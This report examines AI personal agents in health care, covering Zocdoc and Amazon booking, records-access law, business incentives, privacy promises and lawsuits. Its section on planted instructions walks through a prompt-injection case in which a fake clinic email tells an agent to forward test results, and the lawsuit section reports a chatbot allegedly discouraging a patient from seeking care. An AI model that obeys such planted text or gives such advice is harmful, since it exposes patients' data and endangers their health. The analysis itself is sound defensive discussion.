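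### Booking a doctor

Zocdoc, an American website for booking medical appointments, has made the opposite choice from Amazon. It brought booking to Google's Gemini in August and opened its system to outside agents on 28 October. Its chief executive, Oliver Kharraz, called this a "contrarian move" because much of the industry is wary of agents (Hughes, 2026, *Zocdoc invites AI agents to book appointments on behalf of patients*).

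Zocdoc checks the doctor's licence, the patient's insurance and whether the slot is free before it confirms a booking. *Zocdoc Opens Scheduling Access to Autonomous AI Agents* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Zocdoc's traffic from agents had doubled every ten days since early September. That is roughly a thirtyfold increase in under two months, though the traffic may have been very low to begin with.

Since 3 December, Muse users have been able to book through Zocdoc too. *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta's Muse* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it covers more than 200,000 doctors and other clinicians. Muse can also check some patients' deductibles, the amount they must pay before their insurance starts to contribute. The agent of the woman with low haemoglobin could already read her records through one connection, and now it can get her a confirmed appointment through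 another without pretending to be a person on a clinic's website.

Yesil points out that an agent can match a patient to an open slot but can't yet judge whether a complicated case belongs with that specialist. He also expects bookings for the wrong type of visit, and cancellations by patients who run several agents at once. Clinics pay Zocdoc for new patients, so an agent that searches only there will miss a better clinic that doesn't take part.

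How each company makes money probably explains much of the difference between Zocdoc and Amazon. Zocdoc gets paid when a patient books, even if an agent makes the booking. Amazon also earns money from what shoppers see before they buy, most of which an agent skips.

Hospitals want full calendars, but they also want patients to stay with their own doctors, and they have to deal with any mistakes. Emory's Nabile Safdar described two options for hospitals, blocking patients' agents or building their own agents. Hospitals could also follow Zocdoc and let outside agents in through a connection they control.

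Hospitals can buy an agent of their own from Amazon. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) describes this agent, Amazon Connect Health, which answers a clinic's phone. Since November, it has been able to handle a whole call on its own, including a booking, a request for a prescription refill and a question about parking. It gives no clinical advice and passes callers to staff if they raise an urgent concern, get frustrated or ask for a person.

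Amazon reports that at UC San Diego Health, the system cut about a minute from calls that used to average four. That frees about 630 staff hours a week, which implies nearly 38,000 calls a week. The share of callers who hang up before getting through has fallen by 30 percent. These are Amazon's own figures, and they measure the hospital's efficiency rather than whether patients got the right appointment.

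If the woman calls such a clinic on Friday evening, its agent can offer her the first free slot. The clinic has no reason to have its agent mention that another clinic across town could see her two weeks sooner. If she doesn't realise her result may be urgent, she might ask for a routine visit and get one. Her own agent can compare clinics and check whether her haemoglobin has been falling, but it may not have information on which visit type the clinic uses for suspected bleeding.

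The two agents would complement each other if they could communicate. But the clinic's agent would first have to let hers through the identity check, which is designed to confirm that the caller is the patient.

Amazon is on both sides of these calls, since it owns the One Medical clinics, sells Connect Health to hospitals and offers patients an assistant called Health AI. Pennic (2026) reports in *Zocdoc Launches Care Access Network to Make Providers Bookable* that Zocdoc's bookings are also available through Health AI. Zocdoc agreed to this arrangement, so it fits Amazon's stated rule. But Amazon benefits from another company's openness to agents while keeping agents out of its own store.

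### A right to read, but not to book

American law treats reading a medical record differently from booking a visit. Patients have long had a right to copies of their records, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and the federal rules that followed in 2020 extended this right to access through apps. Companies that make certified record systems must provide a standard connection through which an app of the patient's choice can fetch her data once she has logged in and agreed.

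Rules against "information blocking" bar hospitals and doctors from unreasonably interfering when patients use apps to get their health data. The rules allow exceptions, for example to deal with a specific security threat. A hospital may warn a patient that an app looks careless with her data, but it generally can't refuse the app for that reason. A separate rule requires many publicly funded insurance plans to share claims data with patients' apps in the same way.

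Since 2025, the federal government has also pushed companies to build such apps. That July, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the largest public insurance programmes, announced voluntary pledges from more than 60 companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to make records easier to share, and some promised apps for patients, such as AI assistants and digital check-in to replace paper forms. ChatGPT's and Muse's connections to medical records followed in 2026.

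These rules cover only information about the patient that already exists. A clinic's free slots aren't part of her record, and the rules don't require a clinic to accept a booking from an app or negotiate a bill with one. A hospital may therefore have to give her blood test results to an agent but be free to turn that agent away when it tries to act on them.

The nearest European rules have the same gap. European data protection law gives patients a right to a copy of their data. The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, adds a right to view records online and download them in a common format. That right covers patient summaries and prescriptions from 2029, and test results, scans and discharge reports from 2031. Patients can also authorise someone else to see their records, but that has to be a human being. An agent could use the file that a patient downloads,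 but the regulation gives it no right to book anything.

### Should services have to accept agents?

The best argument for agents is that people can already make requests for each other. If the woman's daughter called the clinic to make an appointment for her, the receptionist would probably book it. Software that makes the same request with the patient's permission shouldn't need a separate agreement with every clinic. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Knight First Amendment Institute, supported Perplexity in court, according to *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

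Refusals can also harm competition between agents. Meta can negotiate with Zocdoc and thousands of hospitals, but a small company with a more loyal agent probably can't. If services choose which agents to admit, they may favour those that send them business. That could give a user's agent a reason to please the clinics it is supposed to compare.

Services also have a good case for blocking agents. An agent that holds a patient's password can do almost anything she can. If somebody hijacks it with instructions hidden in an email, the clinic sees only a valid login. If the agent books a routine visit for the wrong problem, it wastes a specialist's time and takes a slot from another patient. The clinic has to sort out these problems even though it had no say in how the agent works.

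Agents can also put a heavy load on a booking system. If 500 patients' agents check a calendar for cancellations once a minute, they make 720,000 requests a day, which a small clinic's website might not be able to handle. The clinic could avoid most of these requests by running a waiting list that notifies agents when a slot opens.

These problems are a better reason to set conditions on agents than to shut them all out. A clinic could require an agent to identify itself, limit how often it checks the calendar, and ask the patient to confirm the type of visit. Riedl and Desai want agents to disclose whom they represent, and Amazon is right that a shop should know when it is dealing with software. But identification is hard to achieve under present rules, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, which gives companies like Perplexity a reason not to do it. A duty to identify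 would work much better if there were also some limit on when services could refuse agents.

That limit should probably be stricter for a clinic than for a shop. Someone whose agent can't use Amazon can buy the same kettle elsewhere, or order it themselves in two minutes. A patient may have only one gastroenterologist within an hour's drive. If the patient is blind or too ill to wait on hold, an agent may be the only practical way to book without help.

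American law already requires businesses to accept one kind of go-between. Deaf people can make phone calls through a relay service, in which an operator speaks their typed words aloud, and disability rules require businesses to treat these calls like any other. Unlike an AI agent, though, the operator only passes messages on and doesn't make choices.

European banking offers a closer model. Since 2018, banks in the European Union have had to let licensed outside companies read a customer's account and start payments if the customer agrees. The companies must identify themselves to the bank. If a company starts a payment the customer didn't authorise, the bank refunds the customer first, then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault.

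A similar rule for health care could license agent providers, give them access to booking systems and make them pay for appointments their agents waste. But many clinics are small, whereas banks are large and had regulators to oversee the change. A practice with two doctors and a paper diary has no online booking system for an agent to connect to, so it could be expected only to answer the agent's phone calls.

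## Company terms, privacy law and incidents: who profits and who answers for harm

Users have to trust the companies that run their agents, whether or not clinics and shops give those agents access. A provider may hold someone's test results, emails and shopping history, and it also has to make money.

### How the companies earn

On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that he expects Muse to eventually earn more per person than Meta's existing apps. According to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), those apps bring in several hundred dollars a year from the average American who uses Muse. Most people would use Muse free, and Meta would charge businesses a fee on the purchases Muse arranges. People who want stronger models or heavier use would subscribe, as would companies that use Muse for work.

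Zuckerberg didn't say how large the fee would be. If it were 5 percent, a free user would have to spend $6,000 a year through Muse, or make 30 purchases of $200, for Meta to earn $300. That is a lot for one person, but not for someone who books family holidays and buys groceries through Muse. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year even if the subscriber buys nothing through Muse.

The fees give Meta a reason to want Muse to buy things. Suppose the woman with low haemoglobin asks Muse what to do about her iron. Meta could earn a fee if Muse orders a supplement, but earns nothing if Muse asks about painkillers, learns about the ibuprofen and tells her to raise it with a doctor. Muse might still give the better advice, but Meta would have to make sure the fee didn't influence it.

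Meta doesn't yet expect Muse to pay for itself. Zuckerberg said it needs a lot of computing power, and that Meta's existing business can support it until costs fall and revenue grows. That business is mostly advertising, which brings in $59.36 billion a quarter, according to PPC Land. A company that subsidises an agent could raise its fees or prices later, when users would find it hard to leave.

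OpenAI's income from ChatGPT subscriptions doesn't depend on which clinic a patient chooses. In its help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*, OpenAI promised not to show ads in the separate health space it opened in January. But since July, people have been able to use their health records in any ChatGPT conversation. OpenAI later promised not to use connected records to choose ads, which doesn't rule out showing ads.

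Amazon can profit at several points. It sells goods and advertising in its store, charges patients for One Medical membership and sells hospitals an agent that answers the phone. When a patient asks Amazon's Health AI about a symptom, Amazon gains if she books at One Medical instead of an independent clinic. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protects One Medical patients' records because One Medical is a medical practice, so those patients don't have to rely on Amazon's promises alone. But the law doesn't stop Amazon from recommending its own clinics.

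Parduhn describes the smart ring maker Oura's plan to buy the primary care company Counsel Health, reportedly for $625 million. Oura could then sell both the ring that detects a racing heart and the consultation about it. This might catch some illnesses early, but it might also produce too many alerts, depending on how Oura charges. A false alarm that leads to a consultation would earn Oura money if patients pay per consultation, but cost it money if they pay a flat fee.

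### Promises about training and advertising

OpenAI's promise about training is weaker than it was at launch. In July, OpenAI told users that it would not train its models on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever training setting they had chosen. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, excludes only the synced data itself from training. OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from the data, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

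For the woman with low haemoglobin, this means her laboratory file stays out of training. But when she asks whether a haemoglobin of 9.8 explains her tiredness, the conversation may contain the number, her age and her symptoms, and OpenAI may train on it if her settings allow. She can turn this off, but somebody who read the July announcement had no reason to check, because OpenAI had said the setting made no difference to these conversations.

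OpenAI also says in the notice it doesn't sell personal data or use synced records to target ads, but it doesn't repeat its July promise to keep conversations about those records out of ad targeting. It may update the notice, and it says only that it "may" email users about important changes.

Meta's promises depend on which of its AI products a person uses. It has promised to keep Muse conversations out of its ad systems, and it lets users opt out of training. But in October 2025, it announced that conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, would influence the ads people see. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots, according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to avoid this was not to use Meta AI. A coalition of 36 privacy, consumer and civil rights groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate.

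So Meta promises not to target ads using a blood test that someone tells Muse about, but makes no such promise if they tell Meta AI. People could easily confuse the two, especially since they can message Muse in WhatsApp. Zuckerberg also told investors that users will be able to connect Muse to Meta's other apps if they want it to improve their content and ads. As he described it, the connection is optional, but Meta will have a reason to make it look attractive.

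Nothing in Muse's design yet prevents Meta from breaking its promise. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that the promise will remain a matter of policy until Meta releases its planned encrypted version. Even that version couldn't control what shops do with their own records. Many online shops send Meta purchase data to measure how well their ads work, and Meta's promise about conversations doesn't clearly cover this data.

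### What the law adds

Whether HIPAA protects a medical record depends on who holds it. When a patient sends her record to a consumer app, the app's copy generally isn't protected, even though the clinic's copy still is. Andrew Crawford of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios that the United States has no general privacy law to fill the gap (Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026)).

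When hospitals need OpenAI to work under HIPAA, it sells them a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, that comes with the necessary contracts. A patient using ordinary ChatGPT can't get such a contract, even if she connects the same medical record.

EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) reproduces a warning from the website Startup Fortune that a hospital can't sell a patient's diagnosis to an advertiser, but OpenAI faces "no such federal constraint". This is a little too strong, because OpenAI has told users that it doesn't sell their data, and the FTC can take action against a company that deceives its customers. Several other laws also apply, depending on where the user lives.

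| Law | Whom it binds | What it adds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | Limits on using and sharing records | The federal health department and state attorneys general |
| FTC Act and health breach rule | Most companies, including many health apps | A ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and a duty to report breaches | The FTC |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Companies that handle consumers' health data | Consent for uses the service doesn't need, and signed permission for sales | The state attorney general and consumers |
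| Nevada's health data law | Much the same companies | Similar consent rules | The state attorney general |
| European data protection law | Companies that serve people in Europe | Usually explicit consent for using health data, and rights to access and delete it | National regulators and individuals |

The FTC has punished broken promises about health data before. In 2023, GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others despite promising not to. Meta has another reason to be careful, because an FTC order that followed its $5 billion penalty in 2019 forbids it to mislead users about privacy.

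But this kind of enforcement works best when a company makes a clear promise and then breaks it. A company can avoid enforcement by promising less, or by weakening the promise before it changes its practices. The FTC has long argued that a company can't apply a weaker policy to data it collected under a stronger one unless users agree. That could matter for people who discussed their records with ChatGPT under the July terms, since OpenAI doesn't say in the November notice which rule applies to those conversations.

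Washington's law is stronger in that it lets consumers sue. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that some information people give it may fall under the Washington and Nevada laws. But to sue, a patient would first have to find out that a company had misused her data, which she could not easily see from her phone.

Unlike American law, European law restricts the use of health data whether a hospital or an app holds it, and regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. When Muse reaches the European Union on 7 December, letting users opt out of training may therefore not be enough for conversations about health, because explicit consent requires them to agree first. European patients' data is better protected, but fewer agents can use it. OpenAI, for example, hasn't brought its connection to medical records to the European Union.

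### Can a court demand the chats?

American courts can generally order a company to hand over conversations that are relevant to a case. OpenAI says in its notice that it may disclose personal data to meet a legal obligation. An insurer fighting a disability claim or a former husband in a custody dispute might want to know what a woman told her agent about her symptoms.

Medical records can end up in court too, but opposing lawyers face more obstacles to getting them. Under HIPAA, a lawyer who sends a hospital an ordinary subpoena must usually show that the patient has been notified or seek an order limiting how the records can be used. Many states also recognise a privilege for what patients tell their doctors in confidence. No settled privilege covers what patients tell an agent, and Startup Fortune is right to treat this as a loss of protection.

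Deleting a conversation doesn't always erase the company's copy. In 2025, a federal judge in a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted, including those of users who weren't involved in the lawsuit. The order has since ended, but another court could issue a similar one.

Meta's planned encrypted version would help here, because Meta couldn't hand over conversations it couldn't read. A court could still order the user to produce them. The user might also want them as evidence if the agent has given dangerous advice.

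### Planted instructions

Privacy law and company promises deal with what a provider chooses to do with people's data, but an outsider may also take control of the agent. The main weakness is that a language model receives everything as text, including the user's request, the provider's instructions and any emails and web pages it opens. Providers mark where each part comes from and train the model to trust some parts more than others, but this training doesn't always work.

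Suppose the woman asks her agent to find an appointment confirmation in her email. Another message, which looks like a clinic newsletter, contains an instruction for AI systems to forward the patient's latest test results for verification. She would probably recognise this as a fraud, but the agent might mistake the instruction for part of her request.

An attack like this works only if the agent reads text from strangers, has access to private information and can send something out. Removing any one of these stops the attack but also makes the agent much less useful. It can't find the confirmation if it can't read email, or make a booking if it can't contact anybody.

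Attackers can also send the same message to every user. If 10 million Muse users had connected their email and a planted instruction worked on one agent in a thousand, a single mass mailing would hijack 10,000 agents. A provider therefore needs a much lower failure rate against these attacks than it could accept for ordinary mistakes, which nobody is trying to cause.

Each of the providers' defences stops only some attacks. Muse can use a password without seeing it, which makes the password hard to steal, but an attacker who controls an agent that is already logged in may not need the password. Sentinel, the separate program that checks what Muse sends to the internet, could stop test results from going to an unknown address. It would have more trouble with a planted instruction to cancel Monday's appointment, because cancelling appointments is a normal task for Muse. Asking the user first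 would help in both cases if she reads the request.

OpenAI checks how ChatGPT shares health data and has testers attack the system to find weaknesses. These precautions are sensible, but neither OpenAI nor Meta claims that such measures stop every attack, and some got through in Meta's own tests before the launch.

Some security experts think the risk outweighs the convenience. Patrick Wardle, who co-founded a non-profit for Apple security, advised people not to install Muse. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports his warning that malware on a user's own device could exploit Muse's access to "invisibly hijack" the person's digital life. This danger is separate from planted instructions, and Wardle was not reporting an actual theft. Zuckerberg has responded to privacy concerns by pointing to the secure storage for passwords and the coming encrypted version. Encryption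 would keep Meta from reading a user's data, but it wouldn't stop Muse from following instructions planted in an email, since Muse has to read the email to do its job.

An agent can also cause a loss without any attacker, as Sebastian Heyneman's did when it agreed to the sponsorship in Davos. A spending limit would have prevented that and would also cap how much a hijacked agent could spend.

### Lawsuits over advice

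Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT gave him harmful medical advice. He filed the suit in a San Francisco court on 22 July 2026, the day before OpenAI launched its connection to medical records. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes it as reportedly the first case to make such a claim about a general-purpose chatbot. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026) carries a CBS News report on the case.

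According to the complaint, Winters spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. Quartz (2026) reports his claim that ChatGPT told him to rest at home in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. He then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs that is usually caused by a blood clot. His lawyers also allege that ChatGPT used his faith to keep him away from the hospital (Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*).

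Winters blames ChatGPT for two kinds of harm. He says it attributed symptoms of his embolism to something else for six weeks, which delayed his treatment. According to FindLaw, one of his doctors allegedly blamed the embolism itself on his long rest in the recliner. To prove that ChatGPT delayed his treatment, his lawyers would have to show that a doctor would probably have found the problem sooner. To prove that its advice caused the embolism, they would have to show that he would probably have stayed well if he had kept moving. He could win one claim without the other.

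His legal argument is that OpenAI designed a defective product. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* reports that OpenAI disputes the broader allegations and maintains that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. Such a warning may help OpenAI in court, but it is less convincing if ChatGPT then tells someone that he doesn't need a doctor yet.

The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, had sued OpenAI and Altman in the same court on 12 May. They say ChatGPT recommended a combination of drugs on the day he died (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026)). They also say it ignored the growing danger and never encouraged him to get medical help. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said its thoughts were with the family.

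The allegations in both lawsuits are unproven, and both concern GPT-4o, which Futurism's *Not a Doctor* describes as an especially sycophantic model that OpenAI has since retired. Retiring the model doesn't excuse any harm it did, but it does affect one of the Nelson family's requests, that the court halt public access to ChatGPT Health. OpenAI's health features now run on newer models, so the court would need evidence that these are dangerous too.

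The cases are about chatbots that gave advice, so OpenAI can argue that the user decided what to do. That argument would be weaker for a personal agent. If an agent reads a patient's record, judges her case routine and books a visit three months away, she may have only approved the date. The agent's provider would probably point to her approval, and her lawyer would ask whether the agent had told her that waiting could be dangerous. The logs that Yao wants developers to keep would be the most important evidence.

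A lawsuit can establish that a particular person was harmed and, with good enough evidence, that a product caused it. It can also force a company to hand over documents that researchers would otherwise never see. But it can't show how often such harm happens. Suppose bad advice seriously hurt one in a million of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week. That would be 300 people a week, or more than 15,000 a year, and most might never sue because they wouldn't know the advice was to blame. Two lawsuits could therefore result from a rate that high or from a far lower one.

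Some people who use ChatGPT will fall seriously ill whatever it tells them. Very roughly one adult in a thousand has a pulmonary embolism each year, so 300 million people could have around 300,000 cases. Many of these people will have asked ChatGPT about their symptoms first. Some may have stayed at home because of the answer. Others may have gone to hospital because of it, as the Indonesian woman in OpenAI's report did, and they have no reason to sue.

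Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to send incident reports to the FTC. These reports would reveal more failures, but to calculate how often failures occur, the FTC would also need to know how many people had asked about similar symptoms, what the agent had told them and how they were a few weeks later.
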